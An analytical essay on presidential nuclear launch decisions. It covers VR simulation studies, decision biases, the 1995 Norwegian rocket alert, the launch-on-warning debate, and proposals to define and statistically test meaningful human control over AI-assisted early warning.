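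On the call, NORAD's commander judges whether the attack is real, and the head of Strategic Command explains how American forces could respond. The defence secretary and the national security adviser, if they have joined, can raise the political consequences. Public accounts don't mention anyone whose job is to argue that the president should wait.

Outsiders have reconstructed much of the rest. The current list of options is secret, so they do not know how many there are, in what order the president would see them, or whether the list mentions doing nothing. The usual figure of six minutes for the decision is also an unofficial estimate.

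### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a disarmament researcher at the University of Hamburg, turned such reconstructions into a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the president's code card. In *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, D’Agostino (2022) describes how it begins. An alarm sounds, an officer takes the president to a secure room, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command presses for a decision before time runs out.

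Borger (2021), in *15 minutes to save the world*, recalls sitting at the president's desk in a simulation, with three options on paper. The most moderate would kill at least five million people and the largest up to 45 million. He found it hard to focus on the details because people were shouting at him through an earpiece and from screens. The simulation ends when the aide displays the launch codes.

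In late 2021 Weiner and Kütt collected data from students at Princeton University and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped to fund the project. The work consisted of one experiment, which can show what causes people to choose differently, and two controlled observations, which only record what they choose. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a dataset scheduled for release in December 2025, records both the participants' actions and interviews held afterwards.

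Politicians and officials have also tried the simulation, but mostly at demonstrations. The New European's *The brain and the bomb* describes a session with more than 100 officials and experts at the 2020 Munich Security Conference as an experiment. The Princeton programme calls that session a demonstration and dates the data collection to 2021.

Most participants launched, though accounts differ on how many. In December 2021 Kütt told Borger that the great majority had picked one of the three strikes and that "only very few decided not to respond". *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of a podcast interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds launched. Neither account gives the number of participants or compares the students with the professionals, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

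Weiner told Borger that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. Riles reports that Weiner also found that participants fell back on language they had learned and put protecting military forces ahead of human survival. This fits the prominence effect, one of the mechanisms Quist lists in *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*. When goals conflict, people tend to favor the goal that is easiest to justify, and protecting national security is easier to justify than saving the lives of foreigners.

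Weiner and Kütt think their results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would decide rationally. The launch rate alone does not justify that doubt, because someone who believed the attack was real and thought retaliation necessary could have consistent reasons to launch. The launches by people who had heard that the alert might be false are stronger evidence. But the script pushed participants towards launching, with a countdown, an insistent commander and three sheets of paper that all described strikes. If real briefings are calmer, the simulation exaggerates the danger.

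The project's main funder, Global Zero, campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons and used the simulation to argue against launch on warning in its announcement *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*. Weiner said in the same announcement that she and Kütt hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of current policy as well as to study behaviour. These commitments are a reason for someone with different views to repeat the study with a different script, though they do not discredit the data.

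Experiments on students and policy staff can show whether a clock or a list of options changes what people do. Kertzer compared experiments on political elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually responded to the same change in similar ways. But such experiments are a poor guide to how often presidents would launch, because a participant knows that nobody will die, while a president may have thought about the decision for years, or hardly at all. The political scientist Reid Pauly reported in 2018 that players in 26 American war games from the Cold War, many of them officials and officers, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, though they had much longer than 15 minutes to think.

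### Leaving "wait" off the list

A president can always refuse every option, but may not think to do so unless someone mentions it. Weiner tested this in a separate survey, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people chose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. The additional refusals came mainly from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest casualties.

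Weiner concludes that these people wanted to hold back but lacked the presence of mind to say so. They may also have assumed that they had to pick one of the options offered, as surveys usually require. Weiner wants every briefing to present not launching as prominently as the strikes. This is worthwhile under either explanation, because a president under pressure from a commander could make the same assumption. It would take a few seconds, and advisers could still argue against not launching.

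### A smaller strike beside a larger one

The appeal of each strike on the list also depends on the other strikes listed. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war against Iran that the United States expected to win. Participants could continue the war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it quickly. In most versions, between 100 and 40,000 American troops would die if the war continued, and the bomb would save them all. Half of the participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and half that it would kill two million. Later everyone chose again, this time between the ground war and both bombs.

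| Bomb offered at first | Chose it over the ground war | Chose either bomb when both were on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% (28.2% smaller, 4.0% larger) |
| Two million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% (34.9% smaller, 5.1% larger) |

Support for a nuclear strike rose by 12 percentage points among people who had first seen the larger bomb. Judging by the published counts, nearly one in five of those who had chosen the ground war now preferred the smaller bomb, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain".

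Changing one's mind in this way is not necessarily a bias, since someone may believe that saving the troops justifies 100,000 deaths but not two million, and so switch when the smaller bomb becomes available. The other group, which saw only the smaller bomb and the ground war, shows roughly how much of the rise this explains. In that group, 31.6% chose the bomb, four points more than chose the larger one. The remaining eight points, give or take four, seem to come from having considered the larger bomb first.

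Scientific American and *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Post, Slovic and McDermott, 2026) both call this a decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes another look better. In the fuller paper, however, Slovic and colleagues reject that label for the 12-point rise because the added bomb was the less deadly one. They did test a decoy by adding the larger bomb for people who had started with the smaller one, and total support for a strike barely changed.

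The order in which the options were presented therefore mattered more than whether they included a terrible one. A briefer who presents an all-out attack before a limited one might win more agreement than one who starts with the limited attack, even without meaning to influence the president. Nobody has tested this on a president's actual list of options. The survey also concerned a deliberate first strike with no deadline, so it is weak evidence of how many people would launch on an uncertain warning.

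Slovic and colleagues found that support for the smaller bomb was about 46 points higher among people who said it mattered that this bomb was "somehow better" than among people who did not. This difference was even larger, but participants rated the reason after they had chosen, and some may have used it to justify the choice. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To ‘use or not to use’ nuclear weapons*, similarly found that the kind of thinking people described was related to the choice they had just made.

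### Numbers too large to feel

In the same survey, one bomb would kill 20 times as many people as the other, yet support differed by just four points when participants saw only one of them. Slovic uses the term psychic numbing for the way people feel less for each additional victim as the total grows. Two million deaths then feel much like 100,000 until people see the figures side by side.

The number of civilian deaths might also make no difference because people who reject nuclear weapons on principle will refuse both bombs, and people who want to punish Iran may accept either. The number did matter more when many American lives were at stake. With 40,000 troops at risk, half of the participants chose the smaller bomb and 36% chose the larger.

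A separate comparison tests numbing more directly. Some participants could use the bomb to cut American losses from 8,000 to zero, and others to cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. The bomb saved 8,000 soldiers in both cases, but fewer people supported using it when 12,000 would still die. Participants apparently valued the same number of lives less when they were part of a larger loss, although some may have wanted the bomb to prevent every American death.

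Post and colleagues recommend that advisers vividly describe the consequences of each option, including long-term suffering. The most extreme proposal of this kind came from the law professor Roger Fisher, who suggested in 1981 that the launch codes be implanted beside a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill the volunteer by hand before ordering a strike that would kill millions of people far away.

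Vivid information can also increase support for an attack. Support for the smaller bomb was 14% when the scenario did not mention American losses, and 50% when it predicted 40,000. A briefing that described American deaths vividly but gave foreign deaths only as a number would probably make a launch more likely. During a missile alert, the president's advisers would also have the most reason to describe the American deaths.

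### Anger, advisers and software

Post and colleagues asked civilians and members of the military to imagine a serious attack intended to force the United States to give in. In the military sample, 89% expected to feel very angry and 29% very afraid. Earlier research found that anger makes people underestimate risks and take more of them, while fear makes them more cautious. Angry advisers could therefore push a president towards a launch even without new evidence. But people often predict their feelings badly, and may find it easier to admit to anger than to fear.

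A president's character matters too. To measure punitiveness, or the wish to see wrongdoers suffer, Slovic and colleagues gave participants one point for each of eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty. People with five or more points were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people with one or none. Republicans supported a nuclear strike about twice as often as Democrats, but much of that gap disappeared among people with similar scores. Several of the questions, including those on abortion and gun ownership, also measure political outlook, so the score does not isolate a wish to punish.

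Post and colleagues proposed reducing these influences by requiring consultation and structured dissent, and by comparing nuclear options with conventional ones and with no response. Planners could do much of this while they prepare the options, but the president has little time for debate during an alert. Slovic and Lin (2020) warned that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make such a decision, but the deadline encourages them.

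Armed forces could use AI systems to help with the briefing. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul report on a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and software developers worked through a simulated crisis using AI-assisted information. They warn that such systems are meant to be fast and precise but introduce biases of their own. If software drafted the list of options, its designers would influence the order in which the president saw the options. The designers could also ensure that the list always included "do not launch", which a hurried officer might forget to add.

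Slovic is more pessimistic. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, which introduces his 2026 essay, deception by AI and the failings of the human mind may together make nuclear war inevitable unless countries abolish nuclear weapons. His bomb survey did not test AI advice, so it cannot support a prediction that strong.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was bigger than earlier research rockets from that site and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. The crew of a Russian early-warning radar detected it and thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Starting an attack with a single missile made some military sense, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could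 have blinded its radars. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Ford (2010) writes in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and that he and his commanders had followed the rocket throughout its flight. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. By most accounts the Russians had realised well before then, perhaps after about eight minutes, that it was not coming towards them. These timings come from later reports, and Russia has not published a log of the alert.

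Experts disagree about how dangerous the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident was. Critics of launch on warning often cite it as proof that a harmless event can bring a president within minutes of a decision. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, argued in 1997 that people had exaggerated the danger. Some Russians suspected that Yeltsin had dramatised the episode to distract attention from the war in Chechnya.

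The evidence does not show that Yeltsin was close to launching. An alert that activates the briefcases comes well before an order to fire, and the Russian procedure described above required a formal "missile attack" signal in between. Relations with the United States were fairly good. Even if the rocket had been a weapon, a single missile could not have destroyed Russia's forces, so Yeltsin did not need to launch immediately. An alert showing hundreds of missiles during a crisis would have put him under far more pressure.

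### The dispute over launch on warning

How much a leader loses by waiting is also at the centre of the argument over launch on warning. Suppose that q is the probability that an attack is real. C is the harm done by launching at a false alarm, and L is what the country loses if it waits and the attack is real. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if

q > C / (C + L)

L covers the missiles destroyed in their silos and any further damage those missiles could have prevented. It does not include the people the incoming warheads will kill, because launching does not stop those warheads. If a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad as L, the president should be at least 91% sure the attack is real before launching. The threshold rises to 99% if a mistaken launch would be 100 times as bad, and to 99.9% if it would be 1,000 times as bad. In the earlier example of a severe crisis,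 an alert confirmed by a second sensor had about a 99% chance of being real. That would not justify a launch for someone who thinks a mistaken one would be 1,000 times as bad as L.

Submarines reduce what a country would lose by waiting to launch. The United States has 14 missile submarines, most of them usually at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find them. Each can carry 20 missiles with several warheads apiece. Critics of early launch conclude that the country could retaliate massively even after losing every silo, so launching early gains little and risks starting a war over a false alarm.

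Defenders reply that this calculation begins once an attack is under way, whereas they value the option mainly because it may prevent one. An enemy that knows the silos may be empty when its warheads arrive has less reason to attack them. The option can have this effect even if the president never uses it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said it kept the ability to launch under attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could survive a first strike.

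Ford, a former American arms-control official, makes the same distinction between having the option and having a policy of using it. He thinks critics and officials have often argued about different things. Critics are right that both countries have prepared to launch very quickly. Late in the Cold War, the United States could reportedly fire about 90% of its Minuteman missiles, the mainstay of its land-based force, within three minutes of an authenticated order. But neither country has committed itself to launching that quickly, as officials correctly point out, and both have spent billions on forces designed to survive an attack.

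Critics answer that preparations can turn an option into the expected response. *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (Weiner, 2020) cites their long-standing argument that land-based missiles are especially dangerous because the missiles' vulnerability will lead to launch on warning. Participants' behaviour in the paper's simulation gives this argument some support, since the clock measured the time left to use those missiles. No real president has yet faced such a countdown, so the strength of the pressure remains uncertain.

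The two sides also disagree about whether submarines are enough. A submarine can wait for weeks, but its crew needs an order from someone authorized to give it. If the first explosions kill the leaders or cut their communications, the surviving missiles may be of little use. Defenders also worry about relying on one kind of weapon, in case an enemy someday learns to track submarines. Critics can reply that these are reasons to protect leaders and communications, and that the risk of a false alarm already exists.

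Many critics want to de-alert missiles so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union did this with thousands of warheads. Ford considers that a weak precedent because most of the weapons were ones they no longer wanted. Those who favor keeping missiles on alert fear that in a crisis both sides would race to make their missiles ready again, and that whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. Submarines on patrol would reduce that temptation, but only if they stayed on alert.

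Hawks and doves do not line up neatly on opposite sides of the dispute over launch on warning. Ford recalls that Senator William Fulbright promoted it as an alternative to missile defences, while the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that the policy would increase the chance of "nuclear war by mistake".

Ford proposes keeping the missiles ready but giving presidents less reason to hurry. He would improve missile defences and make command posts and communications better able to survive an attack. He thinks this would make it credible for a country to absorb a first strike before responding, arguably for the first time in decades. Although Ford is sympathetic to the defenders, he implicitly concedes that submarines alone had not made waiting a safe choice.

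Missile defences could lead Russia to build more weapons or keep its forces more ready to launch. Stronger communications carry less of that risk. They also help whether or not a country keeps launch on warning, because a president who can still give orders after the first explosions has less reason to order a launch before them.

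## Testing whether the human in the loop can really stop a mistake

Several governments have promised that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could technically keep that promise with an officer who has one minute to decide, one source of data and no recent practice, and who approves whatever the computer reports. No government is known to have published a test of whether the people in its warning system could stop a false alert. Such a test is possible, but it would be slow and could not answer every question.

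### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has one sentence on the subject, in which the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the newspaper Dawn. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control for Biden, would not call it an agreement, but he thought the matching sentences showed a shared intent.

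That sentence covers only the final decision. Software could detect an attack, classify it as real, summarise the evidence and draft the options, and both countries would still keep their word as long as a person chose one of the options.

The Biden administration made an earlier and broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Informing the president is the warning crew's job, so the promise seems to apply to them too. Britain and France made similar commitments. None of the three governments defined which actions are critical or what the person in the loop must be able to do.

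American law is even narrower. Congress made it US policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the checking of orders from command authorities or the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision does not mention the warning that leads to an order, and it sets no test or penalty.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to test the weapons under realistic conditions. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive appears not to apply to a computer that only reports an attack, because such a computer is not an autonomous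 weapon.

In the broadest text, UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. They expressed concern about automation bias, distorted decisions and shorter response times, which are problems for warning as much as for launching. But they did not define control or oversight, and the resolution is not binding.

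The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but three of these four had already promised human control, so the votes are poor evidence that the countries plan to let machines launch missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American objection to global governance of AI, but that objection was to a companion resolution on military AI in general.

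Little changed in 2026. In October India told a UN committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI or human control. At a December conference that no nuclear power attended, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of these weapons, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

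### AI in warning and command today

Armed forces keep the details secret, so a system already in use could be missing from the public record. The record does show a good deal of older automation and several early-stage AI projects.

American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches with what *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls semi-automated technology, while people interpret the results. Two projects would add to this. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and identify connections that analysts might miss. Neither announcement shows that a warning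 crew is using the software.

Scharre and Depp, two analysts of military technology, told the website War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They knew of some work on protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack, but thought the Pentagon was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence and office work.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is more alarming. It predicts that AI will enter nuclear operations through "left of launch" work, which is stopping an enemy's missile before it takes off, for example by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing the launcher. Its main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions. One of the company's products reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 78% were correct. That figure does not measure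 how often the product was right when it predicted an attack, and the contract is not evidence that anyone has connected the product to nuclear warning.

The article points out a gap in the promises. A government might bomb a rival's missiles with conventional weapons because software predicted that the rival was about to launch. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on would not apply, because nobody would have decided to use a nuclear weapon. The rival might then decide to use one, with even less time than usual to make that decision.

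The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was more automated than any publicly known American system. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. A person still had to act, so the system was only partly automatic. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed.

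### Five conditions that someone could check

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. This goal is usually called meaningful human control, which means that a person has the time, information, skill and authority to refuse. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that China and the United States agree on a definition. Without one, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains, each could use the same words to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. In the same Brookings piece, Melanie Sisson suggests that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, which would close part of the left-of-launch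 gap.

A definition is more useful if an inspector can check whether a system meets it. Five conditions seem necessary, and each is measurable.

The test measures the share of drills in which a crew finishes its checks with enough time left to refuse. Average times are misleading because a crew may need two minutes on average but more than three in one drill out of ten. With a three-minute deadline, that crew could not finish its checks in time to refuse one alert in ten.

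**Independent evidence.** Testers can corrupt one component at a time and count how many of the crew's sources change. If a single fault alters all of them, the crew cannot detect the fault from its screens. The command posts would have passed this test for the fault that occurred in November 1979, because their direct satellite feeds stayed correct. If an AI system writes a summary, testers should also falsify only the summary and count how many crews notice that it conflicts with the original data.

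To check whether practice has kept up the crew's skill, testers can hide the machine's recommendation and measure the crew's sensitivity, d′, on cases new to the crew. They should test on a randomly chosen day, since a test straight after a refresher course measures people at their best. The cheating among launch officers in 2014 is a reason not to rely on written exams.

People need the authority to refuse an alert without being punished. This can be measured by comparing how often they refuse a wrong alert when a senior officer on the line has already accepted it and when nobody has. If they refuse much less often after the senior officer has spoken, their authority is mainly formal. Personnel records can show how many people suffered for refusing in good faith. The count has to include refusals that turned out to be wrong, because officers who are protected only when they are right will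 be reluctant to refuse at all.

If the person in the loop doesn't respond, the system should always avoid doing anything irreversible. Testers can check this by cutting the connection, or telling the person not to answer, and counting how often the system meets that standard. The Iranian unit that shot down Flight PS752 would have failed this test, since by Iran's account its operator lost contact with his superiors and fired anyway. For a nuclear force, people disagree about which default is safe. Those who fear a false alarm want silence to mean "do not launch", but others worry that silence may mean a surprise attack has killed the leaders.

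A system needs all five at once. If each held in 95% of alerts, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 77%. In practice the failures would probably overlap, because a crew that is short of time is also less likely to consult a second source.

### A test with true and false alerts

Measuring the conditions separately does not show whether people would stop a mistake. For that, testers need to give them mistakes to stop.

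The test would run on a simulator with no connection to the live system. Crews would work ordinary simulated shifts, mostly classifying routine launches. Someone outside the crew's chain of command would write two sets of alerts, one of simulated attacks and one of harmless events such as a failed sensor, a research rocket or sunlight on clouds. The alerts would appear at random times, and crews would not be told the day or the type beforehand. On some shifts the computer would wrongly recommend "attack", and on others it would miss an attack that was visible in the raw data. The testers would fix the deadline and the scoring rules in advance, so that nobody could excuse a bad result.

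Tests would have to count both the false alerts a crew accepts and the attacks it dismisses. If they counted only the first kind of error, a crew could get a perfect score by dismissing everything. The table shows three imaginary crews that each judge 300 false alerts and 300 simulated attacks.

| Crew | False alerts believed | Attacks dismissed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 0 (0%) | 300 (100%) | None |
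| Cautious | 3 (1%) | 60 (20%) | 3.2 |
| Skilled but lenient | 15 (5%) | 6 (2%) | 3.7 |

The cautious crew believes fewer false alerts, but the lenient crew is better at distinguishing false alerts from real attacks. If its commander taught the lenient crew to demand more evidence, it could cut its false-alarm rate to 1% and still recognise more than 90% of the attacks. Anyone who scored the crews only on false alerts would have wrongly chosen the cautious crew as the model.

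The most direct way to test the human in the loop is to measure the share of the machine's wrong alerts that people stop. Testers should compare this with the share of correct alerts that people wrongly overrule, and with the results of crews who never see the machine's recommendation. If people stop few wrong alerts and overrule many correct ones, they make the system worse.

The proportion of attacks in the test affects the result. If half the alerts are attacks, crews will learn to expect them and will believe more false alerts than they would on a normal shift. If attacks are as rare as in real life, the test will take too long to include any. Testers could run blocks with different proportions and measure how much the crews' answers change.

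### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose that a crew gets every false alert right. This does not show that its failure rate is zero, because it may have been lucky. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

provided the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

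n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A crew that passes ten exercises in a row could still have a failure rate of one in four. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures, or about 475 if there is one failure. The West Point cadets, who accepted about one wrong answer in 12 from an AI adviser, would fail about 25 times in 300 trials.

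The test needs 300 false alerts and 300 simulated attacks to put the same limit on both kinds of error. A crew that met one alert a week would need more than 11 years. Twenty crews could finish in 30 weeks, but the results from each crew would not be fully independent because its members share the same training and habits. A crew that gets one alert wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too.

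Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the number of trials. If k crews do m trials each, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same crew, the trials are worth roughly

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 crews, 15 false alerts each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are worth only 125, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.4%. More trials with the same crews help less and less. Even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 20/0.1, or 200, which leaves the bound at 1.5%. The testers would have to recruit more crews, and a small warning force may not have enough. They would also have to assume a value for ρ, because a record with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster.

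A 1% failure rate may still be too high. If serious false alerts came at the rate of four in 18 months, crews would believe one about every 37 years, though later checks might still catch the mistake. To cut that to one in 370 years, a government would need a failure rate of 0.1%, which would take 3,000 clean trials to show. The bound also covers only the kinds of alert in the test. Testing crews on 300 versions of a broken sensor reveals very little about how they would handle a fault that nobody has thought of.

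### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

People in a simulator know that their families are not about to die, so they may be calmer than in a real alert, and more willing to refuse because refusing has no real consequences. They also know that someone is scoring them. Presidents and other senior leaders are the hardest people to test, since they have little time for one exercise, let alone 300.

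Most of these differences make the test easier than the real event, so failing it is strong evidence that a crew lacks meaningful control. A pass shows only that the crew can do the task under milder conditions, but that is still better than assuming the ability without any evidence.

It would be reckless to make the exercise more convincing by letting people believe it was real. In Hawaii in 2018 an unannounced drill led to a public warning, and in November 1979 fighters took off in response to test data. Another country may also notice the preparations. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to believing an attack was coming.

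The alert should be a surprise, but the crew should always know that they are using a simulator. The simulator should have no physical means of sending a message to a live command post, and one person outside the exercise should be able to stop it. Commanders should postpone the test during a crisis. These rules make the test less realistic, which is a reason to treat the results as optimistic rather than to relax the rules.

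### Keeping human judgement as the safeguard

One argument for trusting human judgement is that people recognised the false alerts of 1979, 1980 and 1983. An officer can use facts that no programmer included, such as that the satellite system is new or that no political crisis is under way. Agahi makes a similar point about AI, which may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat. India's delegation also made a moral argument at the UN that people should bear responsibility for a decision on this scale.

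Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms, told ChinaTalk that the decision to launch nuclear weapons must stay with the president. His host was not much reassured by the idea of a stressed human with five minutes to choose. Leaving the final decision to a person does not improve the information that person receives.

The historical record also supports human judgement less strongly than it seems to. There were few serious cases, and people often succeeded because they had a separate source of data. On the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot batteries, people approved the mistake or added to it. The argument for human judgement therefore applies only to people who meet the five conditions, and supporters who accept this should welcome the test.

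### Handing more of the work to machines

McGuire also calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. Software does not get bored, and it can compare thousands of sensor readings while a crew reads one screen. Agahi adds that AI could spot a failing sensor by its unusual readings. Schwartz and Horowitz cite researchers who think better detection could give leaders more time to consider a response.

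Software that removed nine out of ten false alerts and no true ones could make a serious alert much more likely to be real. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance would rise from 58% to 93% in a severe crisis, and from 0.14% to about 1.4% in calm times.

But the false alerts that remained would be the ones the software had failed to catch, so people might find them harder to recognise too. Crews would also see fewer false alerts and have less practice at refusing. The software could save little time, because the warning crew takes only about three minutes in Blair's timeline and the missile's flight time would not change. Even that saving would give the president more time only if planners did not use it for something else.

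In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs to automate the response as well, with its own "dead hand", because faster and stealthier weapons could kill its leaders before they had time to respond. An enemy who knew that retaliation was certain would have nothing to gain from killing them. Such a system could also make a mistaken launch less likely. It would launch only after detecting nuclear explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a satellite alert, and a president who trusted it would have less reason to hurry.

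The United States could already retaliate without a dead hand if it lost its president, because it has submarines, airborne command posts and a line of succession. A dead hand would also have to distinguish a nuclear strike from other causes of lost communications. During a war, a conventional attack that damaged a reactor and a communications centre could cause shock waves, radiation and a loss of contact together. The official in the bunker of a system like Perimeter would have few ways to check what had happened, and a fully automatic version would have none. Nobody could test the automatic version in a real nuclear attack, and although engineers could run 3,000 simulated trials in an afternoon, those would cover only situations they had imagined.

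Leaders might also want automation to help them coerce an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO to stay out. Some read an ambiguous threat, some an explicit nuclear threat, and some an explicit nuclear threat that a computer would carry out automatically. Participants found both explicit threats more believable than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them.

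The effect of automation itself is less clear. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation made the threats more credible and respondents readier to back down. Their original paper calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent", although all three samples gave some support to these findings. Compared with ambiguous threats, automated threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and favour more military spending. The public, but not the politicians, thought an automated threat more likely to cause an accident than a non-automated one.

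Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but their results suggest that a government may gain by appearing to have given up human control, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep it. Rivals could not tell from a public promise or threat who or what would really decide.

### Taking away the deadline

A country could instead give up launch on warning or de-alert its missiles, so that nobody has to decide within minutes. India supports de-alerting, and since 1998 it has sponsored a UN resolution that criticises hair-trigger alerts.

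This approach gives crews time to refuse, which training and software can increase only slightly. It also depends less on proving that crews hardly ever fail. After about half an hour, people can tell that an alert was false because no warheads have landed. If the plan is to wait until then, a crew that believes a false alert will cause half an hour of fear but probably not a war.

Opponents can point to the danger to leaders and communications in a real attack, and to the difficulty of knowing whether a rival has changed its plans. Political conditions are also poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that nuclear-armed countries are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.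 The policy centre thinks smaller measures on AI may have better prospects than a return to large treaties.

A government can give up launch on warning without a treaty. It can change its own plans, and its protection against its own false alarms does not depend on whether rivals believe it. Much of the benefit of de-alerting, however, comes from both sides doing it. A government would still need good warning after either step, since an alert might lead it to disperse its bombers or move its leaders, and rivals could misread that.

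Human judgement, better software and a longer deadline can be combined. A longer deadline does the most to reduce the danger of launching on a false alert, because it still helps when the people and the software are both wrong. But waiting longer risks losing missiles or leaders in a real attack, and a test of warning crews cannot measure that risk.

### Air defence and targeting, where decisions are frequent

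Air-defence crews and officers who choose bombing targets also approve or reject a machine's recommendations, but far more often than people who handle nuclear alerts. An air-defence unit may classify hundreds of aircraft in a week. Commanders can therefore replay 300 realistic cases in days and compare the results with what happened in operations.

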